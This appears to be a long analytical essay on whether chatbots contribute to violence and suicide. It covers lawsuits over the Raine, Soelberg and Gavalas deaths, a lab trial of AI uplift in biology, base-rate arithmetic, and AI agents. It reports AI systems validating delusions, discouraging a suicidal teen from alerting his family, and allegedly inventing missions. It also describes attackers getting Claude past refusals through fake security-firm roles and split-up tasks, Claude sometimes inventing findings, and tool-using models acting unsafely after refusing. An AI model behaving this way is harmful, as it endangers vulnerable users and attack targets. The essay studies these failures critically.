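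It is uncertain what the police would have done with a referral. They already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times because of concerns about her mental health, and had once taken guns away. Mother Jones reported that they later returned those guns, and that the authorities said she used different ones in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily and had set a fire while on drugs. A referral might have added little to what police knew. But they might have acted on learning that a disturbed teenager with access to guns was spending days describing shootings, which was the one thing they didn't know.

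The ban achieved little, because she opened another account and OpenAI's detection system didn't connect it to her. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be limiting its own risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may lose track of that person.

Reporting more people has drawbacks too. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, according to Mother Jones. If OpenAI referred only one in every 100,000, police forces would receive 8,000 names, and nearly all of those people would never have hurt anybody. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told the magazine that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police have also mishandled reports that turned out to be justified. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*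 (Geist, 2026) argues that companies should be more open about their safety practices, which would be a better response than more reports to the police.

Threat assessment teams offer a middle course. They combine mental health and police expertise, and collect information from schools, families and employers before deciding whether and how to intervene. Such a team could have combined the flag from OpenAI's reviewers, who had only the conversations, with what the local police knew.

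Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon told OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published in full. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. He didn't mention anything that ChatGPT had written to Van Rootselaar, so the letter isn't an admission that the chatbot helped her. The first extracts from the conversations appeared five months later.

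### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can test what a chatbot adds by giving some people access to a model, denying it to others, and comparing how many in each group complete a difficult task. They need such experiments because they can't rerun a real attack without the chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was larger than any earlier public study of this kind.

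The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including video sites and read-only forums. The other could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. The researchers had the models run without safety classifiers, so the trial comes closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

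The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, which was finishing all three core tasks.

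| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse. Dividing one success rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

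$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. Because so few people finished, chance could easily have changed this figure a lot. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.18, and the models would have appeared to help.

Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Loosely, the data are compatible with models that cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and with models that multiply it by more than two and a half. "No significant difference" therefore means that the trial did not detect an effect, though there may have been one.

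The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that it helps at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished the trial's tasks, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. The results still suggest that very large effects are unlikely for these models and users.

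The participants' progress is consistent with this. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group got that far. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But in another task, which involved choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

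Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Much of laboratory work is handling equipment, so it makes sense that beginners learned it better by watching someone than by reading instructions.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

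The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and by late 2026 the ones in the trial were more than a year old. A better model could avoid the errors with DNA sequences. If those errors stopped people from finishing, avoiding them could raise the completion rate by much more than the trial's average effect suggests, but the trial data can't show how much more.

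In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers existing kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. The decision doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a much later model and because Hong and colleagues asked whether they could detect a benefit, while a developer setting safeguards has to ask whether it can safely assume there is none.

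A cautious developer can't wait for a clear experimental result, because each trial takes months and a newer model is out before the results are published. It has to rely on quicker tests, such as exams on laboratory problems, but these can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Models were already outperforming experts on some biology tests before the trial, and novices who used such models still mostly failed at the laboratory work. A developer that bases its threshold for restrictions on exam scores will probably act too early, while waiting for completed laboratory trials will probably make it act too late. For a weapon that could kill thousands, acting too early is the better mistake, although it means refusing requests from legitimate biologists.

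Even a modest effect would be worth worrying about. In their combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with a range that includes no effect. Since 6.6% of people finished with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two more successes for every 100 people who tried. That is 200 times the increase in the earlier invented example, in which an answer raised a person's chance of success by one in 10,000.

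The participants had a laboratory, equipment, materials and time, and didn't have to hide what they were doing, so those two people shouldn't be counted as two extra bioterrorists. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would need to arrange those conditions, and would then face problems that the trial left out, such as obtaining a dangerous agent and using it. But such a person might also be more skilled than an undergraduate novice and have more than eight weeks.

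### Finding out what the obstacle is

How much a chatbot can add depends on what would otherwise have stopped the person. If the person lacks only a simple public fact, the chatbot can add very little. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who want the fact would find it with a search engine. The chatbot can then help at most the other five, however good its answer is.

Long projects leave more room because small gains multiply. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all ten is

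$$0.7^{10} \approx 2.8\%.$$

If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the total rises to about 10.7%, nearly four times as high. But if novices succeed at one of the ten steps only 5% of the time and the model can't help with it, the whole project can't succeed more than 5% of the time, no matter how much easier the other nine become. This may be roughly what happened in the laboratory, where people with models got further at almost every stage but didn't finish more often.

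A chatbot's advantage over a book should be greatest when something has gone wrong. A book describes the procedure going right, and a beginner whose attempt has failed may not know which page to look at. A chatbot can take a description or photograph of the failure and suggest what to change. Around 60% of the people with models in the trial uploaded images for this kind of help. Those who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells, so the advantage was still mostly theoretical in mid-2025, although people who were struggling may have uploaded more images, which would hide a benefit.

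A chatbot might also help with planning, even for people who can find every individual fact themselves. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now produce, in minutes, "an action plan that they otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". She has seen cases that researchers haven't, and her claim is plausible because putting scattered facts in order takes patience and concentration that a person in crisis may not have. But practitioners see only the people who come to their attention, and even when they know that someone used a chatbot to make a plan, they can't tell how good a plan that person would have made without it.

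Researchers could test this without asking anyone to plan an attack. They could give people a harmless problem with a similar structure, such as organising a complicated event under time pressure, and compare plans made with a chatbot to plans made with a search engine. The results would not apply perfectly to someone suicidal or enraged, but they would be better evidence than the practitioners' impressions or OpenAI's remark that the facts are public.

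A lack of ability is probably not the main obstacle to most shootings and stabbings. In the spring of 2026, a Mother Jones journalist asked ChatGPT an ordinary maintenance question about a common rifle and received a seven-point list. When the journalist repeated the question and hinted at something more alarming, ChatGPT again gave detailed tips and some encouragement. The journalist didn't have to persuade ChatGPT to answer, but a sports shooter could have found much the same advice in a club or an online forum.

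In Finland, a teenage boy used ChatGPT for nearly four months before he stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025, according to court documents reported by CNN. He made hundreds of queries, including some about tactics, concealing evidence and mass killings. A stabbing takes very little technical knowledge, so he probably didn't need hundreds of answers to be capable of one. A threat assessment specialist with psychiatric expertise, who described half a dozen recent cases to Mother Jones, thinks that technical answers also give insecure people "a feeling of power, of getting away with something". If ChatGPT's answers gave the boy that feeling, a test of whether they were available elsewhere would not have detected that effect.

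## What a long conversation can do to a person's will

If ChatGPT gave the Finnish boy a feeling of power, it may have made him more willing to attack without making him more able to. The families suing OpenAI and Google mostly make a similar complaint, that weeks or months of conversation changed what someone believed or wanted, or cut them off from people who could have helped.

The first widely reported case of this kind was in Belgium. Early in 2023 a man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of talking to Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai, and his widow gave the messages to journalists. He was already extremely anxious about climate change when the conversations began. He came to believe that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged the idea and wrote that the two of them would live together in paradise.

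### Adam Raine

The best-known account of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT comes from his family's complaint, and Edelson PC chose the quotations in it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

Both sides agree that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he began talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI relies for this on what he told the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyers quote him as writing, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

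They also quote him giving a false purpose. In March 2025, ChatGPT resisted one of his questions about suicide and offered crisis resources, then answered after he said he was developing a fictional character. OpenAI's misuse argument rests on exchanges like this. But ChatGPT's previous reply had offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing and to listen if he was asking for personal reasons. Raine hardly had to invent a pretext, since he picked one of two explanations that the chatbot had just given him.

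The pretext cannot explain the rest of the conversations either. According to the complaint, Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts within two weeks and wrote several times that he was about to kill himself. ChatGPT suggested that he get help and then continued the conversation. On his last night, it gave him a technical answer even after he had made his purpose plain.

The family's best evidence, in my view, concerns the people around him. In late 2024 Raine told ChatGPT that he lived mainly for his family, so his attachment to them was probably one of the things keeping him alive. The lawyers quote later replies that worked against that attachment. In one, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see. In another, it said it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about this kind of pain. On 27 March, 15 days before he died,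 he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

That reply may have deprived him of a chance of rescue, whether or not any reply made him want to die. It was a but-for cause of his death if he would otherwise have left the sign, his family would have seen it, and they would have got him help in time. His father told a Senate subcommittee that he and his wife had no idea their son was suicidal (Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*), so they would have learned something new from the sign. OpenAI claims that Raine had already reached out to people who ignored him, which would make a rescue less likely. The complaint also describes him hoping that his mother would notice an injury, and she said nothing.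 But she may not have seen it, and a parent who missed an injury could still react to an unmistakable sign.

Other replies were much better. When Raine asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, it said yes and told him the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". A month later, it told him he didn't owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. Both sides can therefore quote the log accurately and give opposite impressions of it.

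The lawyers also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Raine 213 times. His father told the senators that this was six times as often. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT usually writes more than its users do, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. To learn anything from the count, one would have to sort the mentions by what the replies were doing.

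Similarly, the complaint's record of Raine's decline doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of his messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. His father believes that the chatbot "radically shifted his behavior and thinking". But Raine's dog and grandmother had died, he had lost his place on the basketball team, and a worsening illness had moved him to online schooling. If he was getting worse for those reasons, he would also have written more messages, and darker ones. Both explanations could be true, since a lonely person may turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier.

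Raine had told ChatGPT that he planned to die in August, but he died in April. The last conversation may have brought his death forward by months, although he had already made several attempts by then, so August may never have been a firm plan.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025 police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive who lived with her. He had killed her and then himself. Soelberg had posted many of his exchanges with ChatGPT on Instagram and YouTube, so some of the record comes from the user himself, unlike in Raine's case. The Wall Street Journal described the exchanges later that month.

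Soelberg believed that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. He told ChatGPT that the new packaging on a vodka bottle was a sign that someone meant to poison him, and it replied that this fitted "a covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". When he said that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT accepted that too. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a Chinese restaurant receipt, it praised his eye for detail and said that symbols on the receipt referred to his mother and a demon. It also assured him that he wasn't insane and put his risk of delusion "near zero".

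That assurance may have done more harm than any of the replies about plots. Someone who thinks he might be ill has a reason to see a doctor or listen to his family, and ChatGPT's reply weakened that reason.

In December 2025 the bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT accepted "every seed of Stein-Erik’s delusional thinking" and built a universe out of it. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a general reply to cases about users' mental health, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Some of those circumstances are public in Soelberg's case, where police reports of drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts go back to late 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

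ChatGPT can't have caused troubles that began before it existed, but it may have influenced what he did about them. None of the widely reported messages included an instruction to kill his mother. But a man who is sure his mother is trying to poison him may see violence as self-defence, so a reply that confirms the belief can affect his decision even if it doesn't mention violence.

People with psychosis also develop persecutory beliefs about relatives without a chatbot. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who looked at the chats, found themes of persecution that are common in psychosis. Soelberg might have come to fear his mother anyway. The messages are good evidence that ChatGPT strengthened the belief, or at least didn't challenge it when a sensible friend would have, but they can't show how strong the belief would have been without the replies.

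### Why a model agrees, and why people believe it

Sycophancy comes partly from training. People who compare two replies tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly, even if nobody intends it to.

Weeks of messages that treat a plot as real make the chatbot more likely to treat it as real in its next reply. The user reads that reply as confirmation and writes back with more conviction.

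A little probability shows what is wrong with taking the replies as confirmation. If someone reasons correctly, an agreeing reply should change the odds that a belief is true like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{belief is true})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{belief is false})}.$$

A chatbot that knows only what the user has told it will agree about equally often whether his belief is true or false, so its agreement is worth nothing as evidence. But suppose the user treats it as a well-informed friend who would be twice as likely to agree if the belief were true. If he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that his mother is poisoning him, seven agreeing replies will bring him to 56%. Real delusions don't follow a formula, but even a fairly reasonable person could go badly wrong this way, because each reply looks like new evidence.

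*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants considered an ordinary conflict with other people and received either a sycophantic reply or a more independent one. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic reply raised people's rating of how right they were by about 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4. Both effects are far too large to be due to chance.

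The participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more, and were more inclined to return for advice. User ratings may therefore reward developers for replies that worsen people's judgement. Making the reply sound more human didn't noticeably strengthen the effect on judgement. Sycophancy raised the wish to return by about 0.76 points when the reply was plain but only about 0.22 when it sounded human, perhaps because a humanlike manner already had some of the same appeal.

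The experiment measured what people said they would do after reading a reply about an everyday conflict, so it is only indirect evidence about delusion or suicide. It is more relevant to isolation, because someone who quarrels with his wife or mother and then reads that he is right has less reason to make peace with her, and she may be the person best placed to notice that he is ill.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without getting any facts wrong. Mathias Habib was a 15-year-old Lebanese boy whose family is suing OpenAI. His father says ChatGPT led him to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count doesn't show whether the boy or the chatbot introduced the words. But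 an agreeable model could keep returning to a gloomy philosophy that a teenager found interesting, and nobody could correct it with a fact.

Longer conversations should make all this worse, for the same reasons that they weaken refusals. Wall Street Journal reporters found that the longer people talked to chatbots, the more likely the conversation was to lead into a delusional alternative reality, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. That fits the mechanism, but people who are becoming delusional probably also talk for longer, which may explain some of the link.

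### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas was 36 and lived in Jupiter, Florida, where he ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. In the summer of 2025 he began talking to Google's chatbot, Gemini, about problems with his wife. About two months later, on 2 October, he killed himself. His father, Joel, found conversations on his son's computer that filled 2,000 printed pages. He sued Google in March 2026.

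The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts, and its report, which To Vima republished, mostly separates what they contain from what the father alleges. According to the transcripts, Gemini first sympathised with Gavalas about his marriage, and then they discussed whether an AI could be sentient. He had started using a voice feature that responds to the emotion in a user's speech, and he told Gemini it was "way too real". Several times Gemini reminded him that it was a language model engaged in role play. At times it tried to end the conversation, but the role play resumed. In the end it presented death as the only way for them to be together and set a countdown. Gavalas repeatedly wrote that he was afraid and that he worried about his family. In the final conversation Gemini referred him to a suicide hotline a couple of times.

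Most of the rest is alleged. Joel Gavalas says that Gemini sent his son on missions to find it a robotic body, and suggested that federal agents were watching him and that his father couldn't be trusted. According to O'Brien (2026), the lawsuit describes one mission as an attempt to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and leave no records or witnesses. The son told Gemini that he had gone to a storage facility armed with knives to intercept a truck, but the truck never came. If this is accurate, the story could have led to other people's deaths had the truck arrived.

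The failed missions should have made Gavalas doubt the story. When a door code didn't work, Gemini allegedly told him that the mission had been compromised and that he should withdraw. In the formula above, an explanation like that keeps a failed prediction from lowering the odds. Jay Edelson, who represents both his family and the Raines, points out that the addresses were real. An address with no building might have made Gavalas suspicious. A model with more accurate information about the world can therefore make a false story more believable.

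IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports another allegation, that when Gavalas asked whether this was role play, Gemini treated his question as a symptom. This is hard to reconcile with the reminders in the transcripts unless Gemini's replies were inconsistent, which they probably were. A model computes each reply separately from the text so far, and a user who wants the story to continue can ignore a reminder as long as the next reply returns to the story.

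Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The transcripts partly support this. Google also says that its models are designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but "are not perfect". KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that the company later announced a redesigned help feature, which directs users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis. This may help many users, but Gavalas had already received hotline referrals and needed the story to stop.

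Simple agreement explains Gavalas's case less well than Soelberg's. Soelberg brought most of the suspicions, and ChatGPT endorsed them. Gavalas brought loneliness and affection, and if the allegations are true, Gemini supplied the enemies, the missions and the addresses. This can still be called sycophancy, because Gemini was continuing a story they had started together, but much of the content was new.

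Gavalas's wife wanted a divorce, he faced a domestic violence charge, and nobody was paying the mortgage, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*. His father says he had no known mental health problems. These pressures could explain his despair, but they don't explain why he went looking for a robot body or came to think of death as a way of joining an AI. That reason for dying came out of the conversation, and Gemini's replies answered his objections to it. The evidence that a chatbot supplied someone's reason for dying is therefore stronger here than in Raine's case. It is still uncertain whether Gavalas would have killed himself for another reason that autumn.

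### What persuasion experiments add

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot can talk someone into suicide, but they have tested whether it can change people's opinions and get them to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A chatbot can therefore influence what people do as well as what they say they think.

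Slow, hidden persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The experiment had 3,160 participants. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

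Raine, Soelberg and Gavalas had open, intense conversations with chatbots, in those respects closer to the single conversation that moved opinion by 21 points than to the eight weeks with a covert chatbot. Someone who doubts the families' claims could cite the smaller figure from those eight weeks, since Gavalas talked to Gemini for about as long. But the covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, and only when the policy came up, which may not have been often. Raine, Soelberg and Gavalas raised their subjects themselves, returned to them constantly, and mostly read replies that went along with them.

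The larger figure doesn't help the families much either. People can change their minds about economic policy without giving anything up, and a donation costs them a little money. Someone considering suicide or murder usually has to overcome fear, love for other people and a strong wish to live. A persuader that can triple donations may have no effect on these feelings.

These experiments are also too small to detect a rare effect. If a chatbot did terrible harm to one person in 100,000, an experiment with 3,160 participants would almost certainly miss it. At the world's average suicide rate, one would expect about 0.04 suicides among that many people in eight weeks.

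### How many deaths one would expect anyway

The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people killed themselves in 2021, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots, and they are like everyone else and chatbots have no effect on them, the expected number of suicides among them each year is

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 90{,}000.$$

Chatbot users differ from the world's population in age and country, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. Many of these people would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks, some of them about dying. Reporters and lawyers could find many such cases even if chatbots had never influenced anyone.

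Sam Altman's best-known remark on the subject seems to be an estimate of how many suicides to expect among all ChatGPT users. Raine's father told senators that, according to Altman, 1,500 people a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. The WHO's figure comes to about 14,000 suicides a week worldwide, and close to a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT at the time, so the base rate alone gives nearly the same number. Altman's estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to 1,500 deaths a week, or that OpenAI had identified those people.

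In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people. At the world's average suicide rate, about 1,560 of 900 million people would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them were among the 1.35 million, that would be only about one in 870. Nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT in this way survives the week, so a company has many chances to help them or make them worse.

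The same caution applies to delusions. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be 630,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, so hundreds of thousands of users would probably show such signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If they raised or lowered the suicide rate among a billion users by 1%, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths a year. National statistics vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so the change wouldn't stand out. A list of cases is also bound to be one-sided. After a death, the family may search the person's computer and find the conversation, but often nobody else knows when a chatbot has persuaded someone to wait until morning, because there is no inquest or lawsuit.

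A chat log can still be evidence about one death. Doctors can examine what happened to a patient and conclude that a drug killed them, even if the drug saves more people than it kills. In the same way, Raine's message about leaving a sign for his family, and the reply he received, are evidence about his death whatever the average effect of chatbots may be. Judging whether OpenAI harmed the Raines requires that kind of evidence, and a government deciding whether to restrict chatbots also needs to know the average effect.

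### Whether chatbots prevent suicides

There is some weak evidence that chatbots save lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. About 3% of them said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a small fraction of that effect held for chatbot users generally, chatbots would save a lot of lives.

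But the survey had no comparison group, and it missed people who had stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse. Suicidal thoughts also often pass without help, so people may credit whatever they were doing at the time. The lawsuits, brought by families whose relatives died, have almost the same weaknesses.

A chatbot could plausibly help. It is available at four in the morning, and some people will tell it things they are ashamed to tell a friend. Hackenburg's results suggest that a good model could also be persuasive when it urges someone to call a hotline. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who could be notified if the user seemed to need support. That addresses the isolation in Raine's case more directly than another hotline message would, but it works only if the user names someone before a crisis and ChatGPT detects the crisis.

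### A study that could measure the net effect

The obvious experiment would give chatbots to a random half of a large group and count the deaths in each half. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect), the number of deaths it needs is roughly

$$\frac{31}{(\ln R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the risk of suicide with a chatbot divided by the risk without one. If chatbots raise the risk by 10%, $R$ is 1.1 and the study needs about 3,500 deaths. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that means following about 37 million people for a year. Researchers would also have to keep half of them away from chatbots, which is hardly possible now.

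A study of people at high risk could be much smaller. If ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning were 50 times as likely as the average person to die by suicide in the following year (an invented figure), about 730,000 of them would be enough, and OpenAI probably sees more than that in a week. When the company introduces a change, such as a less sycophantic model or a limit on very long conversations, it could give it to a random half of these users first. Independent researchers could then compare the two groups using official death records.

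This would measure the difference between two versions of a chatbot, not the effect of having one. It would still test the families' central claim, because if a less sycophantic version led to fewer deaths, the more sycophantic version's replies must have been causing deaths. The study would be difficult to run, because researchers would have to match accounts to death records in many countries without exposing what people wrote, and some users give no real name. It would also be wrong to withhold a change from half the users for a year if OpenAI had good reason to think the change would save lives, so the method suits changes whose effect is uncertain.

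To measure the overall effect of chatbots on suicide, researchers would have to find places or age groups that gained or lost access on a known date, then compare the change in their suicide rates with the change in similar groups whose access stayed the same. Such comparisons could detect a large effect but would probably miss a change of 1%. Counting suicide attempts treated in hospital would provide more data, since attempts are far more common than deaths, though a chatbot could affect the two differently.

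## When the model carries out the act itself

In every death described so far, a person read a chatbot's replies and then acted. OpenAI's defence relies on the time between reading and acting, when the person could still have changed his mind.

An agent can act without a person carrying out its answers. Developers give a model a list of tools, such as a web browser, a payment system or a program that runs commands, and describe what each one does. The model still only generates text, but when that text is a correctly formatted request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates the next request, and this can go on for hours without anybody reading the output.

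One instruction can therefore lead to harm with no further human decision. We can blame the person who gave the instruction for that choice, as we would blame someone who sets a trap. But the agent's maker can't say that somebody considered the model's output and chose to act on it, because nobody did. The argument that the same facts are available elsewhere is also weaker, since an agent does work in addition to supplying facts. The maker could still reply that the user might have done the work himself or hired someone to do it.

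### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a spying operation in which nobody is known to have died. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, an agent for programmers, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

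The hackers first had to get past Claude's refusal training. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests, much as persuasive users claim a role to get answers from chatbots. Companies do pay security firms to try to break into their networks, so Anthropic can't just train Claude to refuse all such work. The hackers also divided the work so that Claude never saw the whole operation.

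Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems, and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

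Those few minutes matter more than the percentage when judging what caused the attack. The 80% to 90% is a share of the effort, and a person can cause an attack while doing little of the work, as a general does by ordering one. The hackers handed over most of the labour but approved each major step, so a single instruction didn't set off everything that followed.

The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A long operation gives a company thousands of requests to examine, so it should be easier to spot than a single question about a weapon. But the hackers had already broken into some organisations before the bans.

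Outsiders doubted parts of this account. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the attackers, and had given no hint of how it identified them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Other researchers said agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help.

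The complaint about evidence is fair, because only Anthropic has the full logs, and outsiders can't check its estimate of how much Claude did or its identification of the hackers. The suspicion of marketing is less convincing. Anthropic also admitted that spies had used its product and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, though a story about a powerful agent may still attract customers. Some of the credentials Claude reported didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The doubts about ability may have been reasonable in 2025, but later tests have made them outdated.

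Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. This makes the 2025 campaign seem less like a one-off, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

### Whether agents refuse harmful requests

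In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, an early set of harmful tasks for agents that researchers still use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusing a harmful request from failing to carry it out, which matters for any test of this kind. If a model replies that it lacks the right tool, it hasn't refused, and it might do the job once it has the tool.

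In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses to carry it out with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: one for a model without tools, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under extra pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules defined which actions were unsafe, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. One of the tools drafted medication plans, which is probably the closest the test came to a lethal act.

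The third column of the table covers only the harmful requests that a model had refused in conversation. It gives the share that led to an unsafe action when the same model had tools and no extra pressure. The last two columns break this share down by the model's standing instructions.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe action despite that refusal | With neutral instructions | With a safety reminder |
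|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

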